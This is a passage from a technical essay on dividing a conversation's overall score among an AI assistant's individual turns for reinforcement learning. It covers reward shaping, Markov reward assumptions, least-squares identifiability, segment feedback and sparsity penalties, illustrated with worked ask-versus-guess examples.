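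*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proves that a learner choosing by immediate reward still finds the best policy if the turn rewards are the advantages of an optimal policy. Jia and colleagues show that if the learner instead maximizes the sum of rewards over the whole sequence, the advantages of any policy are enough.

Replacing advantages with expected scores can change which policies earn the most reward. Suppose the current policy answers badly after asking and well after guessing, so the expected score is 4 after asking and 7 after guessing. A good answer would score 10 after asking and 7 after guessing. If we reward the first turn with its expected score and the final answer with the conversation score, asking and answering well earns 4 + 10 = 14. Guessing and answering well also earns 7 + 7 = 14, so the 3-point benefit of asking disappears.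 Jia and colleagues construct a task where this kind of reward makes the learner lose at least a third of the available range.

Many algorithms use a model's estimate of the rewards from the rest of the conversation in place of the actual rewards. If the estimate is exact, the choice of decomposition doesn't affect which action the learner favours, because any amount Φ(h) added to the rewards so far is subtracted from the value of the rest. If the estimate is inexact, the choice can matter. Suppose the assistant always answers well and the estimates have so far reached only half their correct size. With the whole score on the last turn, the estimates are 5 after asking and 3.5 after guessing, so the learner correctly favours asking. With rewards of 0 for asking and 5 for guessing, the correct values of the rest are 10 and 2, so the estimates are 5 and 1. Adding the turn rewards gives 5 for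 asking and 6 for guessing, so the learner wrongly favours guessing.

Schulman and colleagues describe a setting, λ, that controls how much an algorithm relies on the estimates. At λ = 1, wrong estimates cause no bias, but the updates are noisier. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proof that when a table stores the values, shaping is equivalent to starting the table at Φ instead of zero. Choosing a decomposition then means choosing an initial guess, and further training can correct a bad guess.

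**Normalizing turn rewards.** Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a trivial difference between decompositions into a large one. Suppose a group has one of each of the four conversations, and asking earns 0 while guessing earns 0.1. If we standardize each turn's rewards separately, the first-turn rewards become −1 for asking and 1 for guessing. Adding the standardized second-turn rewards gives averages of about −0.54 for asking and 0.54 for guessing, so the update favours guessing. If asking earns the 0.1 instead, the update favours asking.

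Using one shared scale for all turns is safer. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains models on social dialogue, proves that this only rescales the update when groups are large and every conversation has the same number of turns. But the scale still depends on the decomposition, and *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups with less variation. In the running example, changing the rewards for asking and guessing from 0 and 0 to 5 and 1 cuts the standard deviation from 3.63 to 2.59, which gives this prompt 40% more weight relative to others.

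*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes an extreme case in which agents earn small rewards for predicting what they will observe next. When every attempt in a group fails, these rewards can account for most of the variation, and the division cancels the coefficient that was supposed to keep them small. Eleven training runs with this combination collapsed. The 1999 theorem didn't strictly apply even before the division, because the potential depended on the policy's own predictions.

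Two decompositions with the same average update can need very different numbers of samples to estimate it. In the earlier calculation with one parameter, a single sampled answer gives an update of 5 or −2 when the last turn gets the whole score, and 2.5 or 0.5 when the question gets a reward of 5. Both pairs average 1.5, but their variances are 12.25 and 1, so the first decomposition needs about twelve times as many samples for the same precision. If the question gets 7, the average score after asking, both answers give an update of 1.5 and the variance is zero.

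Klassen's slides suggest, based on the theorem, using a potential close to the optimal value because this makes learning easier. Shaping was originally meant to speed up learning, so the theorem does little to support the claim that the choice makes no practical difference.

### Uses that the theorem never covered

A use of turn rewards has what Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity tolerance if every way of dividing the same conversation scores among the turns leads to the same result. Finding the best policy for the same users is one such use.

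Ranking single replies by their turn rewards gives the same order however the score is divided among turns only in special cases. For example, a good final answer always ranks above a poor one after the same history. But the order can change when the histories differ. If the whole score is on the last turn, a good answer after guessing earns 7 and a poor answer after asking earns 4. If guessing itself earns 6 and asking earns −2, the good answer earns 1 and the poor answer earns 6.

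When we filter turns by reward, the rewards we assign to each turn can change which policy a model learns, because imitating the turns that pass a filter is not the same as maximizing total reward. Suppose the four conversations are equally common, and we train a model to imitate every reply with a positive reward. If asking earns 5 and guessing earns 1, the filter keeps both openings and only the good answers, so the new model averages 8.5. If asking earns −2 and guessing earns 6, the filter removes every question, so the new model always guesses and can't score above 7.

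Some statements that explain a score depend on the choice of decomposition. "The question earned 5 of the 10 points" is true under one decomposition and false under another, while "A poor final answer would have lowered the score by 6 points" is true under all of them.

Turn rewards may also fail when developers move them to other users or tasks. Suppose a new group of users leaves half the time as soon as the assistant asks a question, and that the assistant otherwise always answers well. If a is the reward for asking, then asking now earns

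a + ½(10 − a) = 5 + a/2

on average, while guessing still earns 7. Asking is the better opening if a is above 4 and the worse one if it is below. The original scores say nothing about a, because none of the original users left at that point.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more negative result for data that give only the expected reward-to-go after each reply, when a turn's reward may also depend on what the user says next. If new users respond to a reply with different probabilities than the old users did, the learned rewards could imply any expected reward for that reply.

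## Assuming that the same kind of turn always earns the same reward

In the running example, the four scores left two free numbers because a final answer could earn a different reward after a question than after a guess. If a good answer earned the same reward in both cases, the conversations would share unknowns, and one conversation's score would help determine another's turn rewards.

This is the Markov assumption. A Markov reward depends only on the reply and a limited description of the present state. For the final answer, the description might be "the assistant is now answering", with no record of how the conversation got there. Turns with the same description and the same sort of reply are one kind of turn, and they all earn the same reward. The running example then has four unknowns instead of six:

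r(ask) + r(good) = 10
r(ask) + r(poor) = 4
r(guess) + r(good) = 7
r(guess) + r(poor) = 1

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that a good answer earns 6 more than a poor one, which we already knew. Subtracting the third from the first shows that asking earns 3 more than guessing, a gap that could be any number without the assumption.

The equations still don't determine the four rewards. We can add 1 to both opening rewards and subtract 1 from both answer rewards without changing any total, because every conversation has exactly one opening and one answer. In the earlier notation, where a was the reward for asking and g the reward for guessing, the assumption requires g = a − 3, but a can be any number.

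### Conversations as simultaneous equations

With more data, it helps to write the equations as a matrix. Let D have a row for each rated conversation and a column for each kind of turn. Each entry is the number of times that kind of turn occurs in that conversation. For the running example:

| Conversation | Ask | Guess | Good | Poor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-good | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
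| Ask-poor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Guess-good | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Guess-poor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If r is the list of rewards and s is the list of scores, an exact fit means Dr = s. Real ratings are noisy, so the usual approach is least squares, which chooses r to minimize

‖Dr − s‖² = Σᵢ (Σⱼ Dᵢⱼrⱼ − sᵢ)²

Suppose there is a list of changes z, not all zero, with Dz = 0. Adding z to the rewards leaves every predicted score the same, so r + z fits exactly as well as r. The rewards are therefore identifiable only if the columns of D are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. In the table, the first two columns add up to a column of ones, and so do the next two, so Dz = 0 for z = (1, 1, −1, −1). Adding this z moves a constant between the turns.

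Some combinations of rewards are identifiable even when the individual rewards are not. A weighted sum of rewards is identifiable exactly when its weights are a linear combination of the rows of D. The difference in reward between asking and guessing is identifiable because its weights are the first row minus the third. The difference between asking and a good answer is not identifiable, since a good answer earns 10 more than asking if a = 0 but 8 less if a = 9.

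Software usually returns an answer anyway, often the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Here that means minimizing

a² + (a − 3)² + (10 − a)² + (4 − a)²

which gives a = 4.25. The rewards are 4.25 for asking, 1.25 for guessing, 5.75 for a good answer and −0.25 for a poor one. Gradient descent that starts with all four rewards at zero ends at the same place. A developer might read the −0.25 as evidence that poor answers do harm, but the minus sign comes from the preference for small numbers. With a = 3, a poor answer earns 1.

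The assumption removes far more freedom in longer conversations. In the earlier tree, with five turns and ten possible branches at each, 11,110 rewards could take any value. If a reward depends only on the position of the turn and which of ten kinds of reply the assistant gives there, there are only 50 unknown rewards, and the scores of all the conversations determine them except for four constants. Each constant is an amount that can be added to the reward for every reply at one position and subtracted from the reward for every reply at another without changing any score.

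If a turn's position doesn't affect its reward either, we can determine the remaining constants. Suppose that in another conversation, the assistant asks twice, then answers well, and scores 12. Then 2r(ask) + r(good) = 12. Since r(ask) + r(good) = 10, asking earns 2, and the other three rewards follow: −1 for guessing, 8 for a good answer and 2 for a poor one. Cao and colleagues study the related problem of inferring rewards from a policy. They derive conditions under which we can recover rewards from a process of limited length if the rule for assigning rewards is the same at every step.

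This solution is correct only if a second question is worth as much as the first. If users find the second question tiresome and it is worth 1 point less, the first question earns 3 points instead of 2, and all the other rewards change too.

### Testing for interactions between turns

Unlike the claim that a score is a sum of unrestricted turn rewards, the Markov assumption can be wrong, and scores can reveal it. In the running example, the assumption implies that

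ask-good − ask-poor − guess-good + guess-poor = 0

because each of the four rewards appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The scores pass: 10 − 4 − 7 + 1 = 0. The rater need not have added anything up, as long as the scores behave as if they were sums.

If the last score were 3 instead of 1, the result would be 2, and no Markov reward of this kind would fit. The turns would interact, because asking would be worth 3 points more than guessing before a good answer but only 1 point more before a poor one. Least squares would still produce rewards, but the scores they predict, 9.5, 4.5, 7.5 and 2.5, would each be half a point off. Asking would appear to be worth 2 points more than guessing, the average of 3 and 1.

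A larger interaction can lead training to the wrong policy. Suppose the four scores are 10, 0, 8 and 6, in the same order. The least-squares predictions are 8, 2, 10 and 4, so a model trained on the fitted rewards learns to guess and answer well, which actually scores 8, even though the first conversation scores 10. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell does not rule this out, because the fitted rewards do not add up to the scores.

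With noisy ratings, the result will rarely be exactly zero even if the assumption is true. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and each of the four conversations has 16 independent ratings, the standard error of the result is 1. An interaction of 2 points would then be barely distinguishable from noise.

The test also needs all four combinations, because rewards can always be chosen to fit any three scores exactly. For example, if no assistant in the data ever asked a question and then answered badly, the data can't test the assumption. In general, the number of independent checks is the number of different conversations minus the number of independent columns in D. That is 4 − 3 = 1 here, and zero when rewards may depend on the whole history.

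Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the same scores also fit decompositions that are not Markov, such as the one that assigns the whole score to the last turn. Passing shows that a Markov decomposition exists, and someone who prefers it to the others is relying on its simplicity. The result also depends on the rating scale. Squaring the four scores would keep their order but change the test result from 0 to 36.

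### Learning a good policy without knowing every reward

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study a learner that sees every state and action in an episode but only the sum of the rewards. For an assistant, this corresponds to having the transcript and one score. Their estimate of the rewards is

r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹Dᵀs

where Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. The term λI penalizes large rewards. It also ensures that the formula has exactly one answer, even when the columns of D are dependent. In the running example, the answer approaches 4.25, 1.25, 5.75 and −0.25 as λ approaches zero. Further ratings of the same four conversations weaken the penalty's effect on the gaps of 3 and 6, but they never provide any information about the constant.

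Their guarantee for the estimate reflects this. With high probability,

(r̂ − r)ᵀ(DᵀD + λI)(r̂ − r) ≤ ℓ²

where r is the true reward and ℓ² grows roughly in proportion to the number of kinds of turn times the length of the episode. In directions where the data vary, DᵀD grows as conversations accumulate, so the error must shrink. In a direction z with Dz = 0, only λ is left to limit the error, and the limit never tightens.

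Even so, the learner can find a good policy. Efroni and colleagues measure its performance by regret, the total expected reward it loses over K episodes compared with always using the best policy. If the learner knows how each action affects the next state, the regret is at most about

(number of kinds of turn) × (length) × √K

apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many conversations, the bound on total regret is only about ten times larger, so the average loss per conversation falls to about a tenth. That version of the algorithm has to solve an optimization problem that is computationally hard in general. Efroni and colleagues also give a practical version that adds random noise to the estimated rewards and works when the learner doesn't know how states follow one another. Its bound is larger but still grows with √K.

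This is possible because changing the free constant does not change the conversation scores, and so does not change any policy's expected total reward. The learner therefore does not need the constant's value.

The uncertainty that matters is about conversations that are possible but missing from the data. If no conversation in the data includes asking twice, the existing scores may not determine how well that would work. Efroni and colleagues' algorithms keep trying policies whose total rewards are uncertain, so they can collect the missing scores. A developer with a fixed archive of rated transcripts can't do this, so the algorithms' low regret doesn't guarantee anything about rewards fitted to such an archive.

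### A stronger claim from causal modelling

*Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) states a theorem that appears to remove the remaining freedom. According to the theorem, the step rewards themselves are identifiable from states, actions and totals, as are the causal links between them.

The theorem assumes that the learner observes every state, every action and the total, which is the discounted sum of the rewards. Each step's reward is a function of some components of the current state and action, plus noise that is independent from step to step, and each component of the next state arises in a similar way. The theorem also assumes that the functions and causal links stay the same over time, that no common causes are hidden, and that variables at the same instant don't affect each other. Finally, it assumes the global Markov condition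 and faithfulness, two standard conditions which together mean that the statistical independences in the data match those implied by the causal diagram.

The appendix also has additive noise and a reward that is a weighted sum of basis functions of the state and action. The unknowns are then the weights, and each basis function's per-episode sums serve as a column of D.

The proof finds the weights by minimizing squared error plus a penalty on large weights, which gives the same kind of formula as Efroni and colleagues' estimate. It concludes that the weights are identifiable because the formula has one solution, but the penalty guarantees one solution for any data, even a single conversation. In the running example, a small penalty gives roughly 4.25, 1.25, 5.75 and −0.25, whatever the true constant is.

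The proof lacks the rank condition that the summed basis functions vary independently across episodes. Enough random variation in states and actions could ensure this, but the theorem doesn't state it as a requirement. As written, the argument shows that a particular estimate is unique, but not that it equals the true reward.

The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks in which the learner received only the total reward at the end. In one task, Ant, the learned step rewards closely followed the simulator's own in the plotted episodes. But the simulator calculates the total by adding up step rewards, so the central assumption was true by construction. The results suggest that the method can recover a Markov reward when one exists and the behaviour is varied, but they are not evidence that users' ratings have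 this structure.

### Rating a conversation in segments

Raters can also score parts of a conversation. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides each episode into m equal-length segments and gives the learner feedback on each one. Every segment then has its own row in D. Since these rows add up to the conversation's original row, segment scores identify everything that the total did, and usually more.

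If a turn's reward depends only on the kind of reply and its position, and every combination of replies occurs, one score for a twenty-turn conversation leaves 19 constants undetermined. This is because adding a constant to every reward at one position and subtracting it from every reward at another doesn't change the score. Scoring four segments separately leaves 16 constants undetermined, because reward can then move only within a segment, and scoring each turn separately leaves none.

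Cutting different conversations at different points can help determine the turns' rewards more than adding segments does. In three-turn conversations, suppose some raters cut after the first turn and others after the second. The first group's scores give r₁ and r₂ + r₃, and the second group's give r₁ + r₂ and r₃. Together, these scores determine all three rewards, although nobody rated the middle turn alone.

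Du and colleagues nevertheless find that extra segments barely help a learner reach a good policy when the feedback is a noisy sum. Apart from logarithmic factors, neither their upper bound on regret nor their lower bound depends on the number of segments, m. More segments give more observations, but each covers fewer turns, and the two effects cancel when estimating the total for a whole episode. In simulations with 100 steps, the regret stayed almost flat as m rose from 1 to 100.

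For thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, the model assumes that the probability of a thumbs-up rises with the segment's total reward along an S-shaped curve. The regret bounds then contain a factor of about exp(Hr_max/(2m)), where H is the number of steps, r_max is the largest possible size of a step reward, and m is the number of segments. For twenty turns with rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, this factor is about 148 with one thumb for the whole conversation and about 3.5 with four. Very good long conversations and slightly worse ones both nearly always get a thumbs-up, so a single thumb gives little information about which is better. Unlimited thumbs would still reveal each segment's total if raters followed the assumed curve. Thumbs therefore require more data than numerical scores but leave the same constants undetermined.

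Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend both results from problems with a table of states to problems where the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. They also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode after seeing it. For thumbs, choosing the cuts according to the features improves the bound by at most logarithmic factors, and equal segments give the best bound. So there is little reason to vary the cuts if the goal is a good policy, but there is a strong reason if someone will read the individual turn rewards.

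Du and colleagues' best guarantee for noisy sums assumes a version of the rank condition, that some mixture of policies makes the average of DᵀD invertible. With a single score per conversation, this fails whenever all conversations have the same length H and the opening situation never recurs, because we can lower every reward by 1 and add H to the reward of every possible opening reply without changing any total. The running example is such a case, with H = 2. Efroni and colleagues' guarantees don't need the rank condition, because of the penalty λ.

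### What the description has to include

Everything so far takes the kinds of turn as given, but someone has to choose them, and the rewards can be badly wrong if the description omits something that matters. Suppose hard problems score 5 points lower than easy ones, and 80% of the conversations in which the assistant asks a question involve hard problems, compared with 20% of those in which it guesses. If asking is really worth 3 points more than guessing and the answers are equally good in both groups, the estimated gap is

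3 − 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0

Asking looks worthless because the assistant asks when the problem is hard. The interaction test wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the difficulty lowers the averages for good and poor answers by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work when there are hidden causes like this. They are hard to avoid in conversation, because a user's patience, expertise and real goal affect both the transcript and the rating but may never be stated.

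Describing each kind of turn in more detail makes the assumption more believable. The description could include the difficulty of the problem, whether the assistant has already asked something, and whether it still lacks a fact it needs. But each added detail splits one kind of turn into several, so conversations have fewer kinds of turn in common. If the description of the final turn includes whether the assistant asked or guessed, the running example again has six unknowns and two free numbers.

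A text embedding is the extreme case of this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and a reward model can use an embedding of the whole history as its description of the state. Two different histories will almost always have different embeddings, so a sufficiently flexible model can assign a good answer one reward after a question and another after a guess. It could represent all three solutions in the earlier table. The reward is still formally Markov, because the transcript is the state, but that is true of any turn reward. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) fits a neural network to the same squared error and calls the problem ill-posed because there are far fewer scores than turns.

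A simpler model on top of the embedding, such as a weighted sum of its 4,096 numbers, does restrict the rewards. With the 1,656 conversations that Lee and colleagues used, the weights could still vary in at least 2,440 independent directions, but a much larger set of conversations might determine them all. The turn rewards would then depend on the assumption that true credit is a weighted sum of these particular numbers, and nobody has much reason to believe that. Another embedding could fit the scores equally well and divide the credit differently.

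A short list of categories that people can read, such as "asks for a missing fact" or "repeats an earlier question", is easier to defend because others can examine and dispute it. A developer can also check it against a model that predicts scores from whole transcripts. If that model predicts the scores of new conversations much better than the summed rewards do, the categories leave something out or the turns interact. If the two predict equally well, the categories are good enough to predict totals, but it may still be possible to add a constant to the reward for every opening and subtract it from the reward for every answer without changing those totals.

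## Assuming that credit is spread evenly or falls on a few turns

Even if a description of the turns predicts the scores perfectly, many sets of turn rewards may still fit. A developer can choose among them by their overall pattern. One who thinks every reply contributes a little can choose the most even rewards, and one who thinks a reply or two decides the outcome can choose rewards that are zero almost everywhere. In practice, either choice means adding a penalty to the training objective. The penalty is a number calculated from the rewards, and training minimizes it together with the error in fitting the scores.

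### Even credit

The usual penalty for uneven rewards is their sum of squares. For the coat conversation, which scored 6, the sum is 12 for (2, 2, 2), 30 for (5, −1, 2) and 36 for (0, 0, 6). The equal split always has the smallest sum, because for a conversation with T turns and a score of S,

Σ rₜ² = S²/T + Σ (rₜ − S/T)²

The first term is the same for every decomposition, and the second is zero only when every turn gets S/T.

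In the running example, the four conversations can't all be split equally, because they share opening replies. But we can add up the squares over the four conversations, giving each the same weight, and make that total as small as possible. Asking occurs in two conversations, so its share of the total is

2a² + (10 − a)² + (4 − a)²

which is smallest at a = 3.5. The same calculation gives 2 for guessing. The later rewards are then 6.5 and 0.5 after asking, and 5 and −1 after guessing. Gradient descent from zero gave 4.67 and 2.67 for the two openings because it counted each opening once, not once for every conversation that contains it. So even the most even solution depends on how we count.

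The 3.5 for asking is half of 7, the average score after asking. When all conversations have the same length, the general rule is that each reply earns

(expected score after the reply − rewards so far) ÷ (turns left, including this one)

where the expected score is the average over the conversations in the data that continue from that point. If a reply changes the expected score, this rule divides the change equally among that reply and all the turns after it.

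Preferring equal rewards is different from preferring rewards that change gradually from turn to turn. The second preference penalizes the squared differences between the rewards of neighbouring turns, (r₂ − r₁)² + (r₃ − r₂)² and so on. If we know only a single conversation's score, both preferences split it equally. If a four-turn conversation scores 7 and we also know that the first reply, a greeting, earned 0, the most equal rewards are 0, 2.33, 2.33 and 2.33, while the most gradual are 0, 1.5, 2.5 and 3. The order of the turns matters only for gradual change. Rewards of (1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5) and (1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5) are equally uneven, but the squared differences between neighbours add up to 16 in the first and 80 in the second.

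Whether rewards change gradually depends on the task. In *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, Xiao and Jiao (2025) measured how strongly each step's reward correlates with the next step's in simulated control tasks where the true step rewards are known. The correlation was 0.92 for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 0.54 for HalfCheetah, a running robot, but 0.01 for Reacher, an arm that moves to a target, and −0.13 for landing a spacecraft. They took the high correlations as evidence against the Markov assumption. That doesn't follow, because a hopping robot's state changes little from one step to the next, so a reward that depends only on the present state and action will change little too. Nobody can make the same measurement on ordinary conversations, because their true turn rewards are unknown.

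### Guidance rewards

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, turned equal credit into a training method. They define the guidance reward of an action in a given state as the average total reward of the past episodes that include it. This amounts to giving every step in an episode equal credit, then averaging each step's credit across episodes. They call this "non-committal" and consider it natural when nothing is known about which steps matter.

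If the four conversations in the running example are equally common, the guidance rewards are 7 for asking and 4 for guessing. Each final answer gets the score of its conversation, because it occurs in only one. Dividing everything by 2, the number of turns, gives:

| | Opening | Final answer | Sum | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-good | 3.5 | 5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Ask-poor | 3.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 4 |
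| Guess-good | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Guess-poor | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The openings have the same rewards as in the least-squares solution, but these rewards are not a decomposition because they do not add up to the scores. The sums are closer together than the scores, and two conversations that scored 4 and 7 have the same sum.

The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell therefore doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the best under these rewards. If the current policy answers badly after asking a question, the rewards can hide the benefit of asking. Gangwani and colleagues reduce this risk by recalculating the averages as the policy changes, so the average for asking rises if the assistant starts to answer well afterwards. They argue that repeating this should keep improving the policy, by analogy with a method that repeatedly selects the best of a population of policies. They leave a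 proof of convergence to future work.

An experiment by Gangwani and colleagues shows why good training results don't imply accurate credit. An agent moved around a 50 × 50 grid for 150 steps and received one reward at the end, which was higher the closer it finished to a goal. Over 15,000 episodes, sensible guidance rewards emerged along the diagonal from the start to the goal. They stayed imprecise in the other two corners, which the researchers point out the agent doesn't need to reach the goal.

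With full transcripts, a late history usually occurs in only one conversation, so there is nothing to average, and each late reply's guidance reward is just its conversation's score, much like the single credit that GRPO gives to a whole attempt. The same problem arose with the simulated robots that Gangwani and colleagues trained, because their exact states never recurred. Each step received its episode's total, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so every step in an episode had the same reward. A neural network that estimated future rewards averaged across similar steps. The robots learned faster with this method than with the three alternatives in the comparison, over five runs per task.

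### Sampling some of the turns

Ren and colleagues' method, randomized return decomposition, began as a way to save computation. Ordinary least squares has to predict a reward for every turn before comparing their sum with the score, which takes a lot of computation when an episode has a thousand steps. Their method predicts rewards for only K of the T turns, chosen at random. It multiplies the sum of these rewards by T/K to estimate the total for the whole conversation, then adjusts the reward model to reduce the squared gap between this estimate and the score.

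Take the coat conversation with K = 1. Under (2, 2, 2), whichever turn we pick, its reward times 3 is 6, so the gap is always zero. Under (0, 0, 6), the estimate is 0, 0 or 18, and the squared gap averages (36 + 36 + 144)/3 = 72, even though the three rewards add up to exactly 6. The average squared gaps for other values of K are:

| Rewards | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
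| (5, −1, 2) | 54 | 13.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 6) | 72 | 18 | 0 |

Sampling therefore penalizes uneven rewards. Ren and colleagues prove that, for each conversation, the average loss is

(S − Σ r̂ₜ)² + T² × V × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

where r̂ₜ is the predicted reward for turn t and V is the variance of the predicted rewards within the conversation. The first term is the ordinary least-squares loss. The second is the penalty, which shrinks as K grows and is zero at K = T.

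At K = 1 the penalty has its full weight, and if all conversations have the same length and the model is flexible enough, the best-fitting rewards are the guidance rewards divided by T, as in the table for the running example. Intermediate values of K give a mixture of the two methods. When conversations share turns, the penalty does more than choose among perfect fits, because it makes the rewards more even even when this adds some error to the totals.

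In their main experiment, Ren and colleagues used simulated robots with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and gave the learner only the sum of the step rewards at the end of each episode. They set K to 64, which gives the penalty about 1.5% of the weight it has at K = 1, and trained 30 times on each task. The method generally learned faster and reached better policies than four alternatives, including the one from Gangwani and colleagues. It also did better on most tasks than a version that subtracts the penalty and so minimizes the ordinary least-squares loss. When they varied K from 1 to 128, relatively large values usually worked better, but raising K above 64 helped little on most tasks.

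A mild preference for evenness helped, but a strong one was usually worse. This doesn't show that the true rewards were even. Ren and colleagues suggest that the penalty may also have helped by reducing noise in the training updates. The tasks probably suit the penalty too, since a robot that runs steadily forward earns a similar reward at each stride.

Xiao and Jiao report better results than randomized return decomposition on most of six such tasks, using a method that predicts each step's reward and an uncertainty for it. For each step, the method subtracts the predicted rewards of all the other steps from the total and compares the remainder with that step's prediction. They say that this captures dependencies between steps. But apart from random noise that the method adds, the difference between the remainder and the prediction can't show which prediction is wrong, because it is the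 same at every step. It always equals the total minus the sum of all the predictions.

Lee and colleagues tried randomized return decomposition on their recorded conversations before they added facial expressions. With 32 sampled turns, its mean squared error in predicting the survey score was 172, compared with 245 for always predicting the average score. The equal-credit method of Gangwani and colleagues had an error of 394, worse than predicting the average. So randomized return decomposition learned something about which conversations people enjoyed. But its turn rewards were almost flat, with a variance of 0.023, and were on average only 0.007 higher when the listener looked pleased than when they didn't. Lee and colleagues call the predictions "very conservative". The penalty would produce this flatness, but so would a failure to learn which replies mattered, and a single training run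 isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

### Why a penalty on absolute values may decide nothing

If a few replies decide the outcome, the natural choice is the decomposition with the fewest non-zero rewards. The coat conversation has three such decompositions, with the 6 on the first, second or third reply, and the score gives no basis for choosing among them.

Finding the solution with the fewest non-zero values is also computationally hard in general, so statisticians usually minimize the sum of absolute values instead. In many problems this produces exact zeros. Reducing a reward from 0.1 to 0 lowers the sum of absolute values by 0.1 but the sum of squares by only 0.01, so minimizing squares does little to push small rewards to zero.

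But turn rewards have to add up to the score, so if none of them is negative, their absolute values add up to the score too. The penalty is 6 for both (2, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 6), so it can't distinguish an even division from one that gives all the credit to a single turn. It is 8 for (5, −1, 2), the only one of the three that gives the hot-water advice a negative reward. When a conversation has a positive score, a penalty on absolute values rules out negative rewards but doesn't determine how to divide the credit among the turns.

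The same thing happens in the running example if we count each conversation separately. The part of the penalty that depends on asking is

2|a| + |10 − a| + |4 − a|

which is 14 for every a from 0 to 4 and larger outside that range. Guessing can earn anything from 0 to 1. These are the ranges we found earlier by ruling out negative rewards.

If we count each branch of the tree once, the first term becomes |a| instead of 2|a|, and the penalty has a single minimum, at a = 4. For guessing, the minimum is at g = 1. A good answer then earns 6 and a poor one 0 after either opening, which satisfies the Markov assumption. But this solution comes from penalizing a reward only once when two conversations share it.

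It is also fragile. Suppose the data contain three differently worded good answers after the question, each with a score of 10, and still one poor answer with a score of 4. The penalty becomes

|a| + 3|10 − a| + |4 − a|

and the smallest total is now at a = 10. Asking earns 10, the good answers earn 0 and the poor answer earns −6. Nothing about the question or the quality of the answers has changed, but rewording a good answer has more than doubled the credit for asking.

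### When a few decisive turns can be found

Penalties on absolute values work well in other fields because the same unknowns appear in many equations. Conversations can have this structure if they share kinds of turn, as under the Markov assumption. Suppose there are seven kinds of reply, A to G, and that one of them is harmful while the others make no difference. We have three conversations of four turns each, and we subtract the usual score from each score so that an ordinary conversation gets 0:

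| Kinds of reply | Score relative to usual |
|---|---|
| A, C, E, G | −5 |
| B, C, F, G | 0 |
| D, E, F, G | −5 |

Only E appears in the first and third conversations but not the second, so E must be the harmful kind. Minimizing the sum of the rewards' absolute values gives the same answer. Three scores are enough here to determine all seven rewards, which least squares alone cannot do.

The answer depends on the assumption that only one kind of turn is harmful. If turns of kinds A and D each lowered the score by 5 points, the three scores would be the same. We can again use the matrix of turn counts, D, to rule out such coincidences. Two solutions with at most k non-zero rewards each can differ in at most 2k rewards. So if every set of 2k columns of the matrix is linearly independent, no two such solutions can fit the same scores.

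Minimizing the sum of absolute values requires a stronger condition. Let z be any list of changes to the rewards, not all zero, that leaves every score the same, so that Dz = 0. The absolute values of any k entries of z must add up to less than those of the remaining entries. Adding z to the true rewards can then reduce the total absolute value of the k non-zero rewards, but it always increases the total for the other rewards by more.

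Without shared unknowns, this condition fails even for k = 1. We can add a point to one turn and take it from another in the same conversation, which gives z two nonzero entries of equal size. Conversations with a common opening don't help much if rewards depend on the full history. If the data contain only one reply after a history, as is usual in real transcripts, changing the potential of that history changes just two rewards, by equal and opposite amounts.

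Knowing the signs of the rewards can help. In some problems, a set of non-negative rewards with enough zeros is the only non-negative set that fits, so no penalty is necessary. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) proves that guaranteeing this for every such set with p positive rewards takes at least 2p + 1 equations. Ten decisive kinds of reply would therefore require at least 21 rated conversations, but even a million would not be enough if they had no kinds in common. When several non-negative sets fit, *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ₁-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (2013) gives the exact condition for one of them to have the smallest sum.

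Some results, such as those in *Random linear systems with sparse solutions* (2016), concern the probability of success when the equations are random, but replies in a conversation are far from random. If an assistant apologizes exactly once after every factual mistake and at no other time, the columns for mistakes and apologies are identical. Assigning −5 to each mistake then fits the scores as well as assigning −5 to each apology, and the two solutions have the same penalty and are equally sparse. More conversations of the same kind can't separate them.

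Sparsity can also apply to the features of a turn. Zhang and colleagues' causal method uses a penalty to remove links between the reward and individual components of the state and action. The reward might then depend on only one feature, such as whether the reply is correct, but still be non-zero at every turn.

### A ruined conversation and a six-step task

Choosing the most even rewards assumes that no reply suddenly decides the outcome, and choosing the sparsest assumes that success never requires a long chain of ordinary turns. Neither assumption holds for all real conversations.

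Suppose ten-reply conversations about organizing files usually score 8. In one of them, the seventh reply tells the user to delete a folder that holds the only copy of their thesis, and the conversation scores 2. It seems reasonable to credit the nine ordinary replies with 0.8 each and the seventh with −5.2.

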